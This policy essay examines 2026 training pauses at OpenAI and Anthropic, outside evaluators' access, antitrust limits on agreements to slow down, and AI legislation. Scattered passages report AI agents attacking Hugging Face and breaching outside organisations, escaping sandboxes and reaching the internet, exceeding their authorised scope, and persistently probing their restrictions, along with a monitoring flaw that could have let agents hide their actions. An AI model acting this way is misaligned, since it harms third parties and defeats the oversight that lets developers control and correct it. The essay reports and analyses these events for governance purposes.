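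Ten days later, Anthropic announced terms much closer to its promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks and safety practices. It can insist on narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly object to them.

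METR is the exception. Anthropic has created three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the company's work on biological weapons, is in that tier. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more freedom after the current review.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their tasks:

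- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for success.
- Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
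- Goodfire will examine what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

This is useful work by respected organisations, but the assessors have less access than employees do. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to staff, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can talk substantively, which would discourage most whistleblowers.

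OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo's terms sensibly let OpenAI redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and they let Apollo explain how the redactions limit its conclusions.

Mowshowitz points out the more serious gap, which is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The planned reports therefore wouldn't show whether OpenAI had really stopped a training run, or restarted it too early. Google, Meta and xAI don't appear to have announced anything comparable to either company's programme.

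### What the companies stopped in 2026

The table lists the main occasions when OpenAI and Anthropic held something back. "None reported" means that no outside body is publicly known to have checked the pause itself.

| Action | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Outside check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that the Astra model had critical hacking ability | RL training of models meant for release, and its largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs, evaluations and safety work | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | Three outsiders studied the attack, not the pause | OpenAI tightened security and began releasing Astra on 3 September |
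| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Tests of OpenAI's defences | 11 days | None reported | Training resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | Its planned October release | Development of other models | Permanent for this model | None reported | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead |
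| Anthropic, summer | Its models breached three outside organisations during faulty tests | External hacking evaluations, and RL in riskier settings | Other model development | Several weeks for the riskier RL | None reported | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
| Anthropic, next model | None; Anthropic calls it a precaution | Pretraining | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks, from November to January | None reported | Still in force; Anthropic may extend it |
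| Anthropic, waiting period | Concern about recursive self-improvement | Use of each new frontier model in capability research | Safety research | 14 days per model | None reported | An experiment that has just begun |

OpenAI described its August pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Right after the Hugging Face attack, it also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then restored these activities one at a time as it decided each was safe. A later post, *Path to Astra* (2026), gives the date when OpenAI's largest run restarted.

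The formal capability thresholds had some effect. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached its safety framework's "Critical" level for hacking, and required extra monitoring whenever anyone used the model with tools. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems. This is some evidence that a company may follow its own framework even when doing so is inconvenient.

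On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had ended its September pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses. If its account is accurate, the extra time was useful, which supports Amodei's claim that companies now have worthwhile work to do during a slowdown.

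OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, described in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), delayed a release more than it slowed progress at the frontier. OpenAI later launched a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published by OpenAI, claims that the new model scores 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI has also rated it "High" for self-improvement, according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology newspaper.

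OpenAI suspended internal use of a model designed to work on one task for a long time. OpenAI explained that earlier models gave up when they hit a barrier, but this one often kept looking for ways to act outside its restricted environment.

Anthropic described its summer pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. Fable 5.1 came out the next day, so the pauses did not stop all releases.

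### What a six-week delay is worth

The November delay is the most interesting case because Anthropic says no incident prompted it. The delay also went beyond the company's own policy, which since February had made a pause depend on a significant lead. Amodei wrote in November that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is why he called six weeks "substantial".

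Anthropic is using the six-week delay to work on safety. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the company has moved dozens of people from model development to security, alignment and monitoring, and is moving well over 100 in total. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing environments to make its weights harder to steal. These changes may matter more than the delay, because the staff could stay in their new jobs after pretraining starts.

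But Anthropic was also speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's research and concluded in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but was very unsure of that figure too.

If Anthropic had stopped all its research for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year, at double speed, would still have produced about 1.8 years of progress at the old rate. The real delay affected only pretraining, so it probably slowed progress less than that. The comparison isn't quite fair to Anthropic, because most of the acceleration came before it promised to slow down. Still, it shows that a modest delay can be hard to notice when progress speeds up this much.

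The 14-day waiting period has the same problem. Researchers can still use the previous model while they wait. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training in July, August–September and September–October. If a new model arrives every five or six weeks and each one counts as an advance, researchers would spend between a third and two fifths of their time using the previous one.

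How much a two-week wait for the latest model slows Anthropic depends on how much better that model is than the previous one. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If they were right, even that short a wait would noticeably slow their work. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. Amodei concedes that 14 days is far less than the waiting period he wants Congress to require.

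Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Scripps News notes that the company had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to its top Mythos and Fable lines, so the pause may be a smaller sacrifice than it sounds.

### Did restraint cost them anything?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that restraint has delayed their work. In August, OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and said its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. In an essay OpenAI published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic's Dario Amodei also spoke of costly delays.

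None of them gave a figure for lost revenue or lost ground, but the claim is believable because a training cluster is expensive even when idle, and neither company had much of a lead.

Investors didn't seem to mind Anthropic's six-week delay, as its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A one-day rise can have many causes, especially when a company has been public for less than two weeks. Still, this one weakens the common argument that shareholders would never let a public company slow down, though a year's delay would test that argument much more.

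### What the other companies did meanwhile

Google doesn't appear to have paused any training. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google employee Logan Kilpatrick said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

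Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a release in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, though he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). xAI, which some reports now call SpaceXAI, supported Amodei's call for a slowdown but doesn't seem to have announced a pause of its own. It had released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, while OpenAI was dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack.

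Developers prepare models months in advance, and Google may have planned its autumn releases before anyone paused, so the releases don't show that Google sped up because its rivals had slowed down. But no developer visibly slowed down in response to OpenAI or Anthropic. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a short pause is worth trying if a rival might join in. So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have each slowed down, two months apart, while Google carried on.

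In its November essay, OpenAI complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs kept to comparable standards. To help, it published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had changed over time, even though this information was commercially sensitive. If every company published such figures for its unreleased models, companies would find it harder to race in secret.

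### How much of this can outsiders confirm?

Outsiders can see whether a company releases a model but not whether it is training one, so nearly everything in the table about dates, causes and safeguards comes from OpenAI and Anthropic themselves. Their accounts are probably true in outline, because hundreds of employees would notice if an announced pause never happened, and information leaks from AI companies. But employees may not know whether their company paused everything it should have, or whether it fixed the problem before it restarted.

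Outside investigations have been limited so far. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let in two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit. They spent six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. RBC-Ukraine reports that OpenAI also changed the final report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public data, although the researchers said the main conclusions had survived.

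Despite having limited access, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a pilot review earlier in 2026, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched everything that affected its working safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

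METR studied Anthropic in more depth. Its researchers worked there from 12 August to 29 October, saw results from unreleased models and interviewed staff. The conclusion they published was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions.

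Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. McCandlish admitted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

Better contracts with outside reviewers won't remove the conflict between openness and trade secrecy, because the facts that show how dangerous a company's research has become are often the ones a competitor would most like to have. A public regulator with a duty of secrecy could see all the evidence without publishing it. The public would still have to trust the regulator, but the regulator wouldn't depend on the company's goodwill for continued access.

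### Could a law have acted sooner?

Supporters of voluntary pledges can reply that pledges were the quickest tool available in 2026. OpenAI restricted its models within days of learning what its agents had done to Hugging Face. It stopped its most capable models in September, when Congress had not yet passed a federal AI law.

Flexibility also let companies deal with dangers that the people writing the rules hadn't foreseen. Most early promises concerned tests before a model's release, but the worst incidents of 2026 happened during training and internal testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring every training run that used tools, but it extended its monitoring within weeks. A legislature that had written the old approach into a statute might have needed years to amend it. An unconditional promise to pause can backfire for the same reason, because a company that expects to be trapped by its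 promise may not make one.

This is a good argument for letting companies act first, but a weaker one for relying on them alone. Governments can act quickly when they have the power and the will, as the US government did in June when it made Anthropic suspend its top models. A regulator can also change detailed rules without waiting for a new statute, as the NIH did repeatedly with recombinant DNA. Most of the voluntary pauses came after something had gone wrong. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not learn until 20 July that its agents were probably behind an attack that had ended a week earlier.

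The managers who can stop a training run in an afternoon can also restart it just as fast, and they decide whether the fixes are good enough while their competitors release new models. The biologists of the 1970s stopped their work on their own but needed a public agency to resume it. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October and told the public three weeks later.

The companies no longer claim that voluntary restraint is enough. Amodei argues that a single company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone, so compliance should be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine. Altman and Brockman also want shared standards, so that careful companies don't fall behind. Diario TI notes that their essay gives the government no specific role. If the companies have to write those standards together, competitors will be agreeing on when to hold back a product.

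## May competitors lawfully agree to slow down?

Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, and an agreement to slow AI development can look like that kind of deal. In the United States, AI companies can probably share safety findings with little legal risk, but a private agreement to limit research would be very risky. A company that slows down on its own faces much less legal risk, because the main American rule applies only to agreements.

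### Automatic offences and weighed ones

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American competition statute of 1890, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts treat only unreasonable restraints as illegal, and they have two ways of deciding which ones are unreasonable.

Some agreements are illegal per se, which means a court condemns them without asking whether they did any harm or had a good purpose. Price fixing is the usual example, and *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, also lists agreements to restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then point to benefits for competition, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would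 have achieved the same benefits.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause as an output restriction and condemn it per se. Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a benefit. An engineers' association once banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court ruled against the association in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

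A 1984 case, *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, is a little more encouraging. The NCAA, which runs American college sports, had limited how many football games its members could televise. The Court weighed the limit's effects instead of condemning it automatically, because teams have to agree on some rules to have a league at all, although it still ruled against the NCAA. AI companies could argue that supplying safe advanced AI requires similar cooperation, but they already sell their models separately, so the comparison is weak.

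David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic. He argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*. Under this doctrine, courts judge a restriction by its effects if it is reasonably necessary to a wider, legitimate collaboration. A short release delay might qualify if it was part of a joint testing programme, but a standalone promise to use less compute probably wouldn't.

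The European Union's equivalent is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which also covers American companies if their agreement affects competition in the EU. It prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements that limit "technical development", which fairly describes an agreement to slow down. The European Commission doesn't have to prove that an agreement had any effect if its object is anticompetitive.

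Companies can in principle justify such an agreement, however, unlike a per se offence in American law. They must show that it improves production or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than it needs to, and doesn't eliminate competition. A pause that covered every leading developer might fail the last condition.

### Which agreements are riskiest?

The table gives a rough ranking for the United States. No court has yet ruled on an AI pacing agreement.

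| Agreement | Legal risk | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings, such as a new way to get round a model's safeguards | Low | Revealing release plans or unreleased capabilities |
| Common test standards | Low to moderate | Designing tests to keep smaller rivals out |
| Common release conditions | Moderate to high | Agreeing on dates, or letting one company's failed test hold up another's model |
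| A joint limit on research speed or compute | High, possibly illegal per se | Having no wider project that needs the limit |

Sharing safety findings has the best precedent. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce US competition law, said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes that statement as a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities and incident reports, but notes that it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate release timing or the pace of development.

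Test standards are usually lawful too, but companies have abused them. In the early 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its model electrical code. The steel makers said plastic was dangerous in a fire. In 1988, the Supreme Court held that they could be liable under competition law. An AI company with a lot of influence over a safety test could exclude rivals in much the same way.

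The legality of agreed release conditions and research limits depends more on the details. Felstead applies competition law to Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which several developers pause if one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. There is little legal risk if each company decides for itself to pause under public pressure. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend than a direct agreement between the companies, but one company's failure still holds back another's product. A formal agreement to pause together carries the most legal risk.

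The legally safest form of restraint is also the weakest. A company that doubts its rivals will want firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating before it slows down. Felstead points out that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an agreement.

Companies could try to pace development without an agreement. Each could watch what the others did, for example through published audits, and decide alone whether to match it. American courts generally accept this, even if all the companies end up behaving the same way. But a company has to be careful about announcing the terms on which it would slow down. In 2006, the FTC accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, of using a public call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war. Valassis settled. Anthropic has said that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading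 developers verifiably did so. The FTC probably wouldn't treat that statement the same way, because it concerns public safety rather than prices, but the two are similar enough to warrant some legal caution.

### Two deals between car makers

Diesel cars can clean their exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue, which turns harmful nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. A bigger tank lets a car use more AdBlue between refills. Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group discussed tank sizes and refill distances, and reached an understanding that none would compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

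The car makers hadn't fixed prices. The Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development, and it reduced the fines partly because the case was new. A joint cap on AI research would limit technical development even more directly. But unlike the car makers, who agreed to hold back a technology that protected the public, AI companies would be holding back one that might endanger it.

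The car makers' case more closely resembles an agreement to hold back safety measures. Roger Alford, a law professor and former official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, warns that AI companies could face a similar case if they jointly decided not to deploy a safeguard, Clubic reports. A common safety standard should therefore be a minimum that any company may exceed. The Commission did not object to some of the car makers' other cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks. Common formats for AI safety tests should be about as harmless.

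The American case was about a deal to do more than the law required. In July 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to cut their new cars' greenhouse gas emissions by about 3.7% a year, while the Trump administration was planning to freeze the national standards. By September, the Justice Department was investigating whether the four companies had unlawfully agreed with one another. It dropped the investigation in February 2020.

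A lawyer in the department's antitrust division later told Congress that its political leaders had ordered the investigation the day after Trump attacked the deal on Twitter. Because the department never went to court, the case didn't settle whether such a deal is lawful. It suggests that a state regulator's involvement won't protect AI companies from an investigation if the federal government dislikes the policy. Trump has dismissed the calls to slow AI down.

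### A real obstacle or an excuse?

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". The second of his three steps needs this support because it includes limits on the rate of progress. Holland & Knight quote a footnote that mentions government mediation or antitrust waivers. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

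Critics called an antitrust exemption unnecessary. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, since the regulation would keep newcomers out. His predecessor Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, rarely agree with the Trump administration, but they also thought existing law was good enough. Kanter said it doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work, according to Mondaq. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse". Europe's competition chief argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

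OpenAI also undercut the case for a waiver. Its top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to talk to them. Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption before starting to reassure the public.

The two sides partly address different questions. The critics are right that companies can discuss safety now, and Amodei probably weakened his case by asking for a waiver for "conversations". But most of the critics' examples involve sharing information, which doesn't show that rivals may lawfully agree to limit their pace. Felstead stresses that a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, private claims for triple damages, and state attorneys general who can sue even if the federal authorities approve.

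In September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and other leaders endorsed it. They also claim that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable.

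The public evidence for that claim looks thin. People can endorse an essay without making a deal, and the companies didn't slow down together afterward. The plaintiffs also cite the employees' July letter, but it asked for government action, and American law generally protects rivals who lobby the government together. Even a weak lawsuit is expensive to fight, though, and a lawsuit against a signed pacing agreement would be much stronger.

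Competition law is therefore a poor excuse for a company not to share safety findings, and no excuse for it not to slow down on its own. But it is a real obstacle to competitors agreeing to limit research.

### Four ways out

The quickest way for competitors to get legal clarity is to ask the authorities first. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a plan, and the FTC can issue an advisory opinion. Stanley Woodward, who was running the antitrust division in September, said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". Such reviews can be slow, but in 2020 the two agencies promised to answer requests about pandemic projects within seven days. A company that blames competition law but never submits a specific plan has made little effort to resolve the problem.

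General guidance would help too. In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They opened an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026 but hadn't published one by July, according to AI Central's newsletter article *The "Safety" Cartel*. One think tank proposed protecting research collaborations below a 25% market share, but that probably wouldn't protect an agreement among all the leading AI companies. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's request for guidance on safety coordination, made well before its chief executive called for pacing. The timing is some evidence that the company's concern is sincere. But guidance only describes what the agencies plan to do, and it can't stop a private lawsuit.

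Another route is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. It requires courts to judge joint research projects under the rule of reason, and limits damages to the actual loss if the companies notify the authorities. AI companies could use it for a shared safety laboratory, but Holland & Knight says it offers only partial protection to pacing agreements. The main problem is that it generally doesn't cover promises to restrict a member's other research, which a pacing agreement would include. It also protects standards bodies, but not the companies that take part in them.

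Congress could write a specific antitrust exemption, which would protect companies from private lawsuits as well as agency enforcement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One noted that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another feared that the technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete.

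The scope of an exemption would matter a great deal. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad one to cover a coordinated slowdown. A safer exemption would cover one published agreement, expire on a fixed date, and exclude any discussion of prices or customers.

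Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might already allow competitors to agree to slow down. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and supervised to meet a threat to national defence or preparedness. The government used it during the pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Using it to slow an industry down would stretch the law beyond its usual purpose and would need the president's support.

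Informal approval from the White House wouldn't be enough to make an agreement to slow down lawful. In 1940, the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, although they claimed that federal officials had known and approved. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is therefore unlikely to protect its six signatories if they agree among themselves to limit their pace.

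The cleanest solution is for the government to set the limit. Felstead argues that the antitrust problem would largely disappear if a statute required developers to stop at defined capability thresholds, because developers who obey a law aren't conspiring. They would then no longer need to promise each other to stop. But in June 2026, Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to pass such a law.

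## Do AI laws and bills limit the pace of development?

None of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States limits how fast companies may develop AI. Most require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. One bill before Congress would let the government halt training in an emergency, and another would ban superintelligence.

| What the measure can do | Laws already passed | Federal bills and drafts |
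|---|---|---|
| Require disclosure | EU AI Act; California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act; Illinois's SB 315 | Great American AI Act draft; FRONTIER Act |
| Require regular outside audits | SB 315 | Great American AI Act draft; FRONTIER Act |
| Block a release | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act, in an emergency; Sanders–Casar bill, for superintelligence |
| Block training | None | FRONTIER Act, in an emergency; Sanders–Casar bill |
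| Limit speed | None | None |

### Laws already passed

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Since August 2025, companies that put a new one on the European market have had to document it and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

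The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. *Article 93* allows it to ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict sales of a model, or withdraw the model from the market. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more.

This power covers the European market, and the Act generally exempts research and development done before a model goes on sale. An American company that had to withdraw a model from Europe could still sell it elsewhere and use it to build the next one. The Commission may still hear about a large model early, because a provider must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

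The three American state laws closely resemble one another, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. Their heaviest duties fall on the largest developers, which must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Only Illinois requires outside audits. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

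These laws come closest to limiting the pace of development by requiring companies to follow their own frameworks. If a company voluntarily promised in its framework to stop training at some capability threshold and then carried on, California could fine it up to $1 million. But the company writes the framework itself and can change it, provided it publishes the change within 30 days.

The duty may also discourage companies from promising anything specific, because California can't fine a company for crossing a threshold that the company never set. Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a bare-bones framework in general terms.

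### What Congress is considering

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require AI developers nationwide to make disclosures like those required in California. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would also have to hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

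The auditors would judge whether a company followed its precautions and whether those precautions were good enough. But Bullock noticed that the draft didn't make clear what would happen if they weren't. A company that hired an auditor and opened its records might not have to act on the findings.

The FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as introduced on 23 July, partly fills this gap. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of duties, each added to the one before:

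- Every developer of a frontier model must publish a safety report when it releases one, and must report critical incidents.
- A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and has revenues above $50 million, must publish and follow a safety framework and undergo an annual audit.
- A developer that has spent at least $10 billion, and has revenues above $5 billion, must let a licensed verifier assess its precautions continuously, with access to unredacted records at any time.

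A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, so a model could stay suspended for about four and a half months before the Secretary had to make a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing and then go to court. The fine for breaking an order would be up to $10 million a day for each violation, and wilful violations would be a crime.

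This power would cover models inside a company's own data centres, which matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. But it is only for emergencies. The danger has to be "present or impending", and the harm has to reach at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A company with poor precautions could keep training as long as no such disaster seemed close.

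The bill's test for precautions is also generous. Precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a company that expects its next model to cure major diseases could justify a lot of risk.

Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. The government would then learn much more about how fast AI was speeding up its own development, but it still couldn't set a limit. Obernolte hasn't signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

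The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. Common Dreams reports that it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Companies can now keep building while Congress argues, but the bill would make them wait for those rules, giving them a strong reason to help Congress agree. If Congress still couldn't agree, the pause would last a very long time.

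Amodei's outline of 30 November does contain a speed limit, a compulsory waiting period for new models, but it isn't yet a bill.

### How a law can slow development without setting a speed

An audit delays a company only if the company has to wait for the result. The audits in the Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act would happen on a schedule, so a company could train and release models between them. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants independent audits before release, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. These would delay releases, but they would slow frontier development only if companies also had to pass them before training a model or using it internally.

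Liability makes rushing more expensive. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be unlawful for a person. A company that expected to pay for the damage would have a reason to test for longer, even if no regulator was watching. The bill could also cover some accidents that release rules miss, such as an unreleased model breaking into another company's computers, which would be illegal for a person.

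Fines work in a similar way, but many of the proposed ones are small for the companies involved. A fine of $1 million a day adds up to $365 million over a year, which is 73% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million but only 0.7% for one that takes in $50 billion. The larger company might decide that going faster was worth the money. The European maximum would cost it $1.5 billion, and defying an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act for a year could cost it about $3.7 billion. Its managers would probably worry more about the threat of prosecution than about either fine.

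On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5. Bullock explains that, in practice, this meant withdrawing the model from the public entirely. He criticises the government for using powers that were not designed for AI and that gave the company no due process.

Similarly, in 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks, then restored it with new privacy information and age checks. In both cases a government removed a leading AI product almost immediately, without using an AI statute. Neither order required the company to stop training new models.

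### Have these laws slowed anyone down?

There is little sign so far that AI laws and bills limit the pace of development. California's law has been in force throughout 2026, when METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before. They might have improved even faster without the law, but having to publish documents and report incidents is unlikely to slow a company of that size much.

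The clearest case in which a law may have slowed development is OpenAI's decision in August to hold back work on Astra until it had better monitoring. OpenAI was following its own safety framework, and California law requires large developers to follow theirs. But OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, which is a simpler explanation than fear of a $1 million fine. The European Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so it is too early to judge their effect.

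### The fight over state laws

Republicans in Washington have been trying to override state AI laws since 2025. That July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC, an American privacy group, argues that a president has no power to cancel state laws.

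Legal pressure may work even if EPIC is right. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law that relies mainly on notices to the public.

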